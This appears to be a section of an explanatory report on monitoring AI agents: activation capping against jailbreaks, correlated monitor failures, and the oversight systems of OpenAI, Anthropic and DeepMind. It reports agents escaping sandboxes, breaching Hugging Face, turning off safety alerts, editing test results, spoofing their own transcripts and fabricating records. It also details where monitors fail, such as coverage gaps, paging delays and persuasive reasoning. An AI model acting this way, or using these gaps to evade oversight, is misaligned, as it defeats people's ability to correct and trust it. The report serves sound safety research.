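To find the axis, Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. They wrote five different instructions for each role and asked the same 240 questions with each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model in its ordinary state. A language model rated how fully each answer expressed the role. For each role, they then averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for ordinary answers minus the average for fully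 role-played ones, much like a persona vector.

A token's score along the axis, called its projection, is higher when the model is closer to its ordinary state. To set a minimum, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 ordinary and role-played answers. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and got the best balance of safety and capability with the 25th. The clamp is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

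where h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the minimum. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2. Activations of (3, 1) have a projection of 2.6 and stay as they are. Activations of (1, 1) have a projection of 1.4, so the clamp adds 0.6 × v and changes them to (1.36, 1.48), whose projection is exactly 2.

The clamp acts at every token, before the model computes the next layer. In Qwen 3 32B, it covered 8 of 64 layers, and in Llama 3.3 70B, it covered 16 of 80.

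Lu and colleagues tested the clamp on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. The clamp reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without the clamp, 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks worked, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the clamp's settings based on these test results, so it might work less well on new attacks.

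They found that models also drift away from the Assistant end of the axis without an attack, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. When they replayed one such conversation with the clamp on, the model no longer encouraged the user's delusions. But distance along the axis doesn't directly measure harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers.

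The minimum is also close to normal operation. The average ordinary answer has a projection near the 25th percentile, so the clamp probably makes small changes to many harmless answers. The reactor's interlock, by contrast, acted 22 degrees above the highest normal temperature. Users would not know that the clamp had acted. Requests to write in a particular author's voice also moved the models away from the Assistant end, so a novelist might get blander prose, and none of the four benchmarks tests fiction.

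A minimum that was set for English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97, and two of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.89, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the languages.

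On average, ordinary activations were above the English minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The clamp would therefore change the model's normal state in all 30, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. These changes might help, since pushing activations towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to a jailbreak from 51% to 23% in a related test in nine languages. But that test didn't measure the quality of ordinary answers, and no person had checked the machine translations of the prompts.

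### Whether monitors fail together

A plant's interlock normally has its own sensor, logic and valve, whereas activation capping puts all three inside the model's own computation. A probe has a similar weakness, because it depends on how the model it guards has processed the text. If the model processes a disguised request for a poison as a recipe, its activations may represent a recipe, and every probe on that model reads those activations. Agreement between two such probes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate thermometers, and two-out-of-three voting would help less.

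Measurements only partly confirm this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards one at a time with 100 harmful requests and compared which requests got through. The results for two probes on different layers of the same small model had a correlation of 0.646, the highest of any pair. But two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.620, and the experiment was too imprecise to tell these figures apart. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. The result shows neither that the probes were independent nor that sharing a model made them fail together.

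Monitors outside the model can also share weaknesses. In Anthropic's comparison, two such classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with a classifier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Replacing a judge with a better model may therefore add less protection than the new model's error rate suggests.

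Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for gates on tool calls. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate used 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language-model judges.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
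| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of these judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In the reactor example, only 5% of the false readings had a shared cause.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share of actions that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent layer would. For the rules and one judge, n is about 2.1.

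The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from a field they were not written for. An attacker who knew the rules could also avoid them, and Yang's test did not include such an attacker. Some actions are harder for every judge, which explains 32% to 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

Monitors that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. Zanolini's main test paired each of four small models with each of the three sources, making 12 monitors to check payments. A forged invoice could fool every monitor that read it, but not those that read the supplier's record or website. One rule therefore approved a payment only if the monitors in favour had read at least two sources between them. It was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and blocked 0.9% of correct payments compared with 7.4%.

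One planted note caused so many monitors to block a payment that the only monitors still approving it had all read the same source. As a result, no approval rule could both pay every correct invoice and stop every fraud in the test. Adding a simple program that compared the payment with the accounting record solved the problem, because written arguments could not change the program's result.

Different methods can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a statistical monitor with a language-model judge. The monitor detected every case in which the text an agent was working from had become corrupted, while the judge detected 18%. But the judge detected every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal.

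### Stopping first or asking first

The main argument for automatic stops is that people react too slowly. A 500-token answer takes about 10 seconds to generate, and nobody could review it before the user reads it. A single command can damage a computer before anyone can step in. Chips shut themselves down when they overheat for the same reason.

Asking a person also helps only if someone responds. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. That judge's miss rate would be 1.4% if reviewers stopped all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviewed them and they went ahead.

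One reason to ask first is that when real problems are rare, most flags can be false. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day, fewer than 1% of the probe's flags were right. Ending an answer on a false flag wastes a few seconds of one user's time, but cancelling a long session can waste hours of work. The cause of a flag may also be unclear. In the GitHub case, the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results. Its user could have said which one applied, though breaking out of the sandbox was wrong under either.

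OpenAI's session monitor combines the two approaches by pausing automatically and letting the user decide what happens next. This suits an agent that oversteps its instructions, because the user knows what they wanted. It would protect poorly against misuse, because a user seeking help with a weapon would choose to continue. Anthropic's weapons classifiers stop the answer without giving the user that choice.

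A pause is also useful only while the harm can still be prevented. Pausing an agent's session can't undo an email it has sent or a database it has deleted, so such actions need a gate before the tool runs.

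## Watching AI agents and alerting people

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before anyone looks at its work, so a monitor has much more to judge than when a model answers one question. These stretches are also getting longer. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, where a turn is the time it works before handing control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

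### Judging a session instead of a sentence

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a program without changing its results. The agent works for two hours and makes 300 tool calls. At call 40 it runs the program's tests, and one fails. At call 120 it opens the file of expected test results, and at call 121 it changes one of those results. At call 300 it reports that every test passes.

Programmers often correct mistakes in test files, so call 121 looks ordinary on its own. A monitor has grounds to flag the call only if it also has access to the failed test, the instruction not to change the results, and the final report.

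A single sentence in an agent's chain of thought can also look worse than it is. An agent may write "I could get around this check" and then decide against it because the user would object. A monitor that examined only that sentence would flag the agent even though it followed its instructions.

Monitors for agents therefore read long stretches of a session, which takes a lot of compute if they do it often. If a session runs to a million tokens and a monitor rereads everything after each 10,000 tokens, it makes 100 checks and reads about 50 million tokens in total. Reading the session once, at the end, takes one million, but by then the agent has finished. Reading only the latest 20,000 tokens at each check takes about two million, but may miss relevant earlier events. A monitor can save some of this work by caching its earlier calculations, but operators still have to choose between early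 warnings, full context and low compute use.

### OpenAI's monitor of March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received everything the agent had seen and done. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor reviewed sessions after they ended, examined both tool use and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

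*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* calls this monitoring "real-time" and says it covered tens of millions of interactions. "Real-time" is an overstatement, because the monitor started only after a session ended. A person could learn within the hour that an agent had uploaded a file to the public internet, but the monitor could not prevent the upload.

The monitor found attempted uploads of this kind. It also found agents that disguised commands or called other copies of a model to get around a restriction. OpenAI attributed these cases to the agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and said it had found no sabotage or scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals).

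OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, as well as others, and offered this as evidence that it worked. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of employee reports. If there were 20, flagging all of them would show with 95% confidence that recall was above 86%, but only for cases as noticeable as the ones employees report, which rarely involve an agent that has concealed its actions well.

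Some readers also objected to using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor. It was one of OpenAI's newest models, so it could be checking copies of itself, and a model that had begun to scheme might not report them. OpenAI's researchers took the concern seriously but still preferred their strongest models as the main monitors. Most of the misbehaviour they saw came from an excessive focus on completing the task, so another copy would have little reason to hide it. They also ran several monitors on each session, some of them built on older models.

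OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from unusual or local setups. That can still be a lot of sessions, since 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000. An employee who builds an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work. The percentage also depends on what counts as traffic, which turned out to matter more.

### The tests without a monitor

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skills, not writing code for employees, and OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those tests. The 99.9% coverage figure could therefore be correct and still leave out the most dangerous work the company's agents were doing.

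The blogger thezvi writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the model had been loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed, and that the company had run the test without meaningful supervision. The incident doesn't show how well the March monitor could recognise an escape, because the monitor never examined these sessions.

Hacking tests are also harder to monitor than ordinary programming. The agent has instructions to break into computers, so its transcript is full of attacks it is supposed to carry out. A monitor needs information about which computers belong to the test. Without this, it would either flag nearly every session or learn to accept attacks in general.

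### From probes to investigators

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, it also covers most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

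The system reviews activity in four stages, starting with probes on the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned these probes for high recall, so they raise many false flags. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment. For this reason, the system also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity on for further review.

If the probes miss a harmful session, there is a 95% chance that the random sample misses it too. The sample is much better at revealing a new kind of misbehaviour that keeps happening. If the probes miss something that occurs in 60 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, though the next monitor still has to recognise the misbehaviour.

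That monitor is a reviewer built on a language model. It reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. NDTV Profit reports that, for Codex and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, the monitor runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between these checks.

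A limit on the time between checks matters because turns vary in length. If an agent does something harmful at the start of a 45-minute turn, a check at the end comes 45 minutes late. With checks every 30 minutes, the delay is at most 30 minutes and averages 15 if harmful steps are equally likely at any time.

When the reviewer flags a session, an investigating agent takes over. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the agent can read the whole transcript to see how the actions fit together. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation, which helps with hacking tests, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Because few sessions reach this stage, OpenAI can use far more computing power on each one.

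OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Separating them keeps research findings out of the alarm system. Industrial plants do something similar when they send messages that need no action to an alert list instead of sounding an alarm.

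For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs, other system telemetry and records of earlier incidents. The transcript contains what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. If it shows a download from an internal server but the network log shows a connection to an outside address, the mismatch is a reason to alert someone. Relying on the transcript alone would repeat a problem from Three Mile Island, where a light showed that a valve had been signaled to close but not whether it had closed.

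OpenAI doesn't use every step for every workload:

| Workload | Probes first | Comparison with outside records | Paging of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced reinforcement learning runs | No, all activity goes to the reviewer | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | No, all activity goes to the reviewer | Yes | Off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Working hours |
| Other monitored internal work | Yes | Not always; the security investigator can then alert staff directly | Working hours |

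Skipping the probes uses more computing power, but then nothing in those two workloads is missed because of a low probe score, although the reviewer itself can still miss things.

The reviews run alongside the work, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation. OpenAI also leaves a flagged sample's reward unchanged to avoid teaching the model to hide misconduct. An agent can keep working while the monitors examine what it did earlier, so the speed of the alert is important.

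### Who gets paged, and when

Where paging is on, high-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. If the reviewer checks a session every 30 minutes, the investigation fits within those 15 minutes, and a person needs another 3 minutes to begin, someone is looking at the problem at most about 48 minutes after the harmful step. That delay is short for an attack that takes days to prepare, but too long to stop a single command that deletes a database.

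The larger delay comes from waiting for working hours. Only alerts about the most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for everything else. Working hours fill about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so agents that run continuously do roughly three-quarters of their work when an alert would have to wait. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

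Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically during the investigation. In August, OpenAI still relied on staff to pause the activity after a critical flag went unresolved. By October, it was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. The agent would then stop even if the responder was asleep, though the company would lose some work. Every false critical alert at night would also stop a legitimate job until morning, so the number of false alarms would still limit how widely OpenAI could use the safeguard.

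Alerts also have to stay on. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

A version of the system also monitors customers' tool-based use of models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and ask the user to review what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The monitoring covers only some of the interfaces developers use to access the models, and the monitor may have less context when a customer's contract forbids OpenAI from retaining data.

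### A replay and a real escape

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

OpenAI ran the replay on its own monitors, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. The company had strengthened the system because of this incident, so it was testing the monitors on a case it already knew well. A single replay also can't be used to estimate what share of other escapes the monitors would catch, or how many false alerts the same settings would produce.

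It tested the alert but not the response. The July incident happened during an evaluation, and under October's paging rules, alerts from evaluations can page people only during working hours. An alert on a Tuesday evening would have waited until Wednesday morning, with more than half of the 30 hours left. An alert on a Friday evening could have waited until long after the breach, unless the system had paused the agents automatically.

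A case from September 2026 is better evidence because it happened during live training. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still in progress. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and strengthened their containment. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

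The September alert reached someone quickly, but it came from the kind of workload that gets the most attention, and the violation was unusually clear. In an environment with no permitted route to the internet, any outside connection is a fault. There is no comparably simple sign that an agent has misled its user or quietly changed a test.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The company gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell how much recall they would lose by using a cheaper monitor.

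### Delayed review at Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, summarised in Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), describes a system that relies more on automated monitors that read transcripts of internal use after the work is done. These monitors run on weaker models than the ones they monitor, whereas OpenAI prefers the reverse. A weaker model is less likely to share any hidden aims a new model has, but it may fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing.

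Anthropic says that its monitors can examine most of its high-risk internal use, though the report gives no percentage. For some traffic, it reviews only a random 0.2%. That traffic included the sessions in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A problem the monitors could recognise would have to occur in about 1,500 sessions to have a 95% chance of appearing in a 0.2% sample, compared with about 60 sessions for a 5% sample. OpenAI had no monitor on its hacking tests and Anthropic monitored only a small sample of its own, so both lacked the coverage needed for the quality of a monitor to matter.

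Human review was slow as well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the report in October and found that people reviewed cases days after they were flagged. It concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards. In one case, according to a press report that Diario TI cites, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later.

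METR's most surprising result is that a monitor can flag far fewer of a model's actions when it reads the model's chain of thought. In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning apparently gave a plausible justification for each action, and the monitor accepted it. Similarly, the small models among Zanolini's payment monitors made fewer mistakes when they could not read the agent's written argument.

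This result comes from one incident, and a monitor that flags half of all actions might also flag half of the harmless ones, so it isn't a reason for monitors to ignore the reasoning. OpenAI's March monitor used the chain of thought to find agents that planned to evade a restriction, which their actions alone might not have revealed. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, then investigate when they disagree, though this would produce more flags to check.

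In September, Anthropic published figures from its internal platform, where more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors had examined over a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system, which reviews records later, flagged between one and two cases per 1,000.

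If both rates count the same kind of decision, the later review flags 47 to 94 times as often as the live system blocks. A gap of this size makes sense, because a mistaken block interrupts an agent's work, while a mistaken flag only adds to a reviewer's list. But at one flag per 1,000 decisions, a billion decisions would produce a million flags, far too many for people to read, so most must go to further automated review or go unreviewed.

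Anthropic measures its oversight by coverage, latency (the delay before a review) and the rate at which the monitors escalate cases. A falling escalation rate could mean that the agents were behaving better, that the monitors had become worse at detecting misbehaviour, or that the agents had moved on to easier tasks. To tell these apart, Anthropic would also need to measure recall, for example by planting simulated misbehaviour in the traffic.

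### Google DeepMind's insider-threat model

On 18 June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its AI agents. The plan treats an agent like an employee who might turn against the company, and adapts a public catalogue of techniques that human attackers use. Rohin Shah, who leads the company's safety and alignment work, describes the plan in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) as a way to limit harm if alignment fails. An agent might act much faster and on a larger scale than a disloyal employee, so the plan calls for monitors that can detect unusual patterns as they happen.

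DeepMind matches its defences to its models' abilities. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* describes a diagram with four levels of detection for models increasingly able to evade it, including monitoring of the agent's chain of thought, actions and activations. There are also three levels of response for models increasingly able to carry out an attack, including alerts after the fact, limits on access and the ability to shut the agent down. A company following such a plan would not need instant shutdown for a model that can do little damage, but would need good tests to know when a new model had reached the next level.

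The plan proposes to measure monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect misbehaviour and its response time. These combine into one figure:

share of harm prevented = c × R × s

where c is the share of harmful sessions that the monitors examine, R is the share of those that they flag, and s is the share of flags that lead to action before the harm is done. If c is 99%, R is 80% and s is 50%, the system prevents about 40% of the harm, counting every harmful session equally. Perfect coverage would add less than half a percentage point. Acting in time on 75% of the flags would raise the total to 59%.

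The formula also explains how OpenAI could report 99.9% coverage in the spring and still miss the worst incident of the summer. For the hacking tests, c was zero, so improving the other two factors could not have helped.

DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by coding agents, without making the agents wait. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager attempts to help, with no sign of hostile intent. OpenAI had found much the same in March. DeepMind then based a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents, on the prototype. A DeepMind executive told Fortune that parts of the plan were already in use, but the company has not specified which.

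If most flags come from overeager agents, a monitor that looks only for malice will miss most of the damage. Deleting the wrong files does as much harm whether the agent meant to help or to cause damage. The cause matters more for the response, because an overeager agent may stop when the user explains the limits, whereas a hostile one could use the explanation to avoid detection.

Outside reviewers found gaps in what OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring covered, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the gaps in its own.

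### Monitoring as part of containment

By 18 November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which its models use tools, as well as most other settings. It relies on monitoring and sandboxes most heavily during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This makes escapes easier to detect, because a model has to get through several barriers to escape and each attempt can leave a trace.

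According to its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI also tracks misalignment flags from one training step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A single flag may be a false alarm, but a rising rate could mean that training is encouraging unwanted behavior.

Such trends are hard to interpret when there are few flags. Suppose the monitors flag 2 of 10,000 sessions at one point in training and 6 of 10,000 later. Even if the true rate had not changed, there would be about a 14% chance that at least six of the eight flags came from the later point. With 20 and 60 flags in 100,000 sessions each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, though the tasks might have changed instead of the model.

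OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to appear and that its monitors may miss some. Interlocks, which block harmful actions, also prevent researchers from learning what the agent would have done next. OpenAI therefore has other agents search for misbehaviour in test environments, where they can vary the task and let a harmful sequence run to its end. These searches have found models that used other people's credentials, and a kind of failure in which a model made up records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI then uses these cases to test whether its monitors would have raised an alarm.

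## Keeping the record: what operators archive

OpenAI could test its new monitors on the Hugging Face incident only because it had kept a record of what the agents did. An archive, the stored record of telemetry, is useful even after it is too late for an alarm. Investigators use it to find the cause of an incident and the earliest point at which someone could have noticed it. Developers run new monitors on old traffic to see what those monitors would have flagged. Engineers use past scores to set thresholds, and companies use logs to show regulators that they monitored a system as the law requires.

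An archive of only flagged cases can't show whether a new monitor catches harmful exchanges that the old one missed. Suppose there were 100 harmful exchanges last month and the old monitor flagged 90 of them. A new monitor that catches 98, including the same 90, would find only 90 in the archive, the same number as the old one. The operator would learn of the other eight only by keeping unflagged traffic too, or at least a random sample of it.

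### The size of a full record

Suppose a model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, and each activation takes up 2 bytes. Storing all the activations for one token then takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes. For a service that processes a billion tokens a day, that would be about 1.3 petabytes daily, enough to fill about 44 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

| What the operator keeps | Per token | Per day | Over six months |
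|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of all layers | 1.3 megabytes | 1.3 petabytes | 240 petabytes |
| Activations of one layer | 16 kilobytes | 16 terabytes | 3 petabytes |
| Text, as token numbers | 4 bytes | 4 gigabytes | 732 gigabytes |
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 2 gigabytes | 366 gigabytes |

The activations take up about 330,000 times as much space as the text. An industrial plant's data historian saves space by discarding changes too small to matter, but nobody knows which changes in activations are small enough to discard safely.

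Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, argues that operators can't feasibly keep everything a model computes, and that probes for specific concepts are a reasonable compromise. Six months of scores from one probe would fit on a laptop. An engineer can use them to count how many exchanges the probe would have flagged at a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8. But scores from a probe for misuse contain little information about flattery or deception, so testing a different probe still requires activations.

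An operator could also keep full activations only for flagged passages. If those passages contain 0.1% of all tokens, their activations take up 1.3 terabytes a day. This would help researchers study problems the monitors already detect, but not the ones they miss.

### Recomputing activations from stored text

The weights and the input determine a model's activations, so an operator can store the text and recompute the activations when someone needs them. The second run is faster than the first because the model can process the whole text at once, as it does a prompt. A model with about 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so keeping a copy of every version adds little to the archive.

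To reproduce a run, the operator has to keep the exact version of the weights, because a product name may cover several versions over time. The operator also has to keep everything the model received, including hidden instructions and tool call results, and a record of how the software divided the text into tokens. Any settings that change the computation have to be recorded too. For example, if activation capping was on during the original run, the rerun has to apply the same cap.

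Recomputing activations on a fixed text is easier than regenerating the same answer. A rounding difference might change a probe's score from 0.830 to 0.831, which matters only if the threshold lies between the two. During generation, the same difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model produces, and everything after that token may differ.

Investigators have to rerun an agent to learn what it would have done in other circumstances. They might change one tool result and see whether the agent still breaks the rules. If its behaviour changes, they need to be able to rule out numerical rounding as the cause.

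If the operator also kept the original scores, a clear difference from the recomputed ones may reveal a faulty chip.

### Why identical requests get different numbers

Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, as in ByteDance's replays of training. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first, and then adding the result to 256, gives 258.

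A common explanation for varying answers was this rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a GPU finish their work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to batch size. For speed, GPU programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore give slightly different results depending on how busy the system is, even though repeating it in an identical batch would give identical results.

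Thinking Machines Lab solved this by keeping the order of additions the same at every batch size. This slows the service, because the programs can no longer adapt to the load. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast programs, verifies the tokens they generate with a reproducible calculation, and goes back to correct any that differ. Operators can limit the extra work to requests that need reproducible answers.

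*BlockLock* (November 2026) fixes the batch size and the shape of the calculation for each deployment. The programs can then stay fast for that shape, but operators have to archive it so that investigators can use it later.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that random choice of tokens is a separate source of variation. The software chooses using a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Storing the seed makes the random draws repeatable, but rounding can still change the probabilities they apply to, so an operator needs both the seed and reproducible arithmetic to regenerate an answer exactly.

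Even then, investigators need the same model, software and type of chip. *DiFR* (2025) notes that real services often mix several types of GPU and versions of the software. It also notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can depend on other requests in the batch. Activations recomputed from the same text could therefore differ by more than a rounding error. Higher numerical precision reduces rounding differences, but according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) it does not guarantee identical results.

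### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 reconstructing what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. The copy's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

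The investigators had to request data from OpenAI because they had no direct access to its systems. At first they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later, broader search for any agent that had used the main message board produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Part of the gap arose because resetting an agent's container, the isolated workspace in which it ran, wiped the recent part of its transcript. An archive that receives each action as it happens would lose less.

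The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Storing a timestamp with each action would have avoided this work and, at 8 bytes each, would have taken 2.4 kilobytes for 300 tool calls.

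Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have detected one.

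The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could recompute the model's activations from the transcripts or test how it would behave if one detail changed. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of activations.

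If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens and the model had the dimensions in the table, the text would take up about 26 gigabytes and the activations 8.5 petabytes. Keeping the text was the practical choice, but later work on activations therefore depends on access to the model.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model whose agents had broken into another company, but it can still let investigators run that model in a sealed environment as long as it keeps the encrypted weights.

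### Keeping records out of the agents' reach

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the test's automatic grader would read the transcripts to check how they had found their answers. Some worked out how to replace part of the software that ran their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

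The investigators found false tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but better fakes would have been harder to notice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, but both could be true if OpenAI means that no agent edited a stored log. A fake tool result is already false when the logging software records it.

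An operator can prevent later editing by immediately sending every record to a separate system where the agent's computer can add entries but not change or delete them. Some agents tried to delete logs inside their own containers, although they suspected that the real transcript was elsewhere.

The message board was less secure because it was stored in Artifactory itself. Agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

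An operator can also detect changes to a record with a hash, a short number calculated from the record's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash. If the calculation for each record also includes the previous record's hash, altering an old record changes every hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole archive could recalculate all the hashes, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest one outside the archive.

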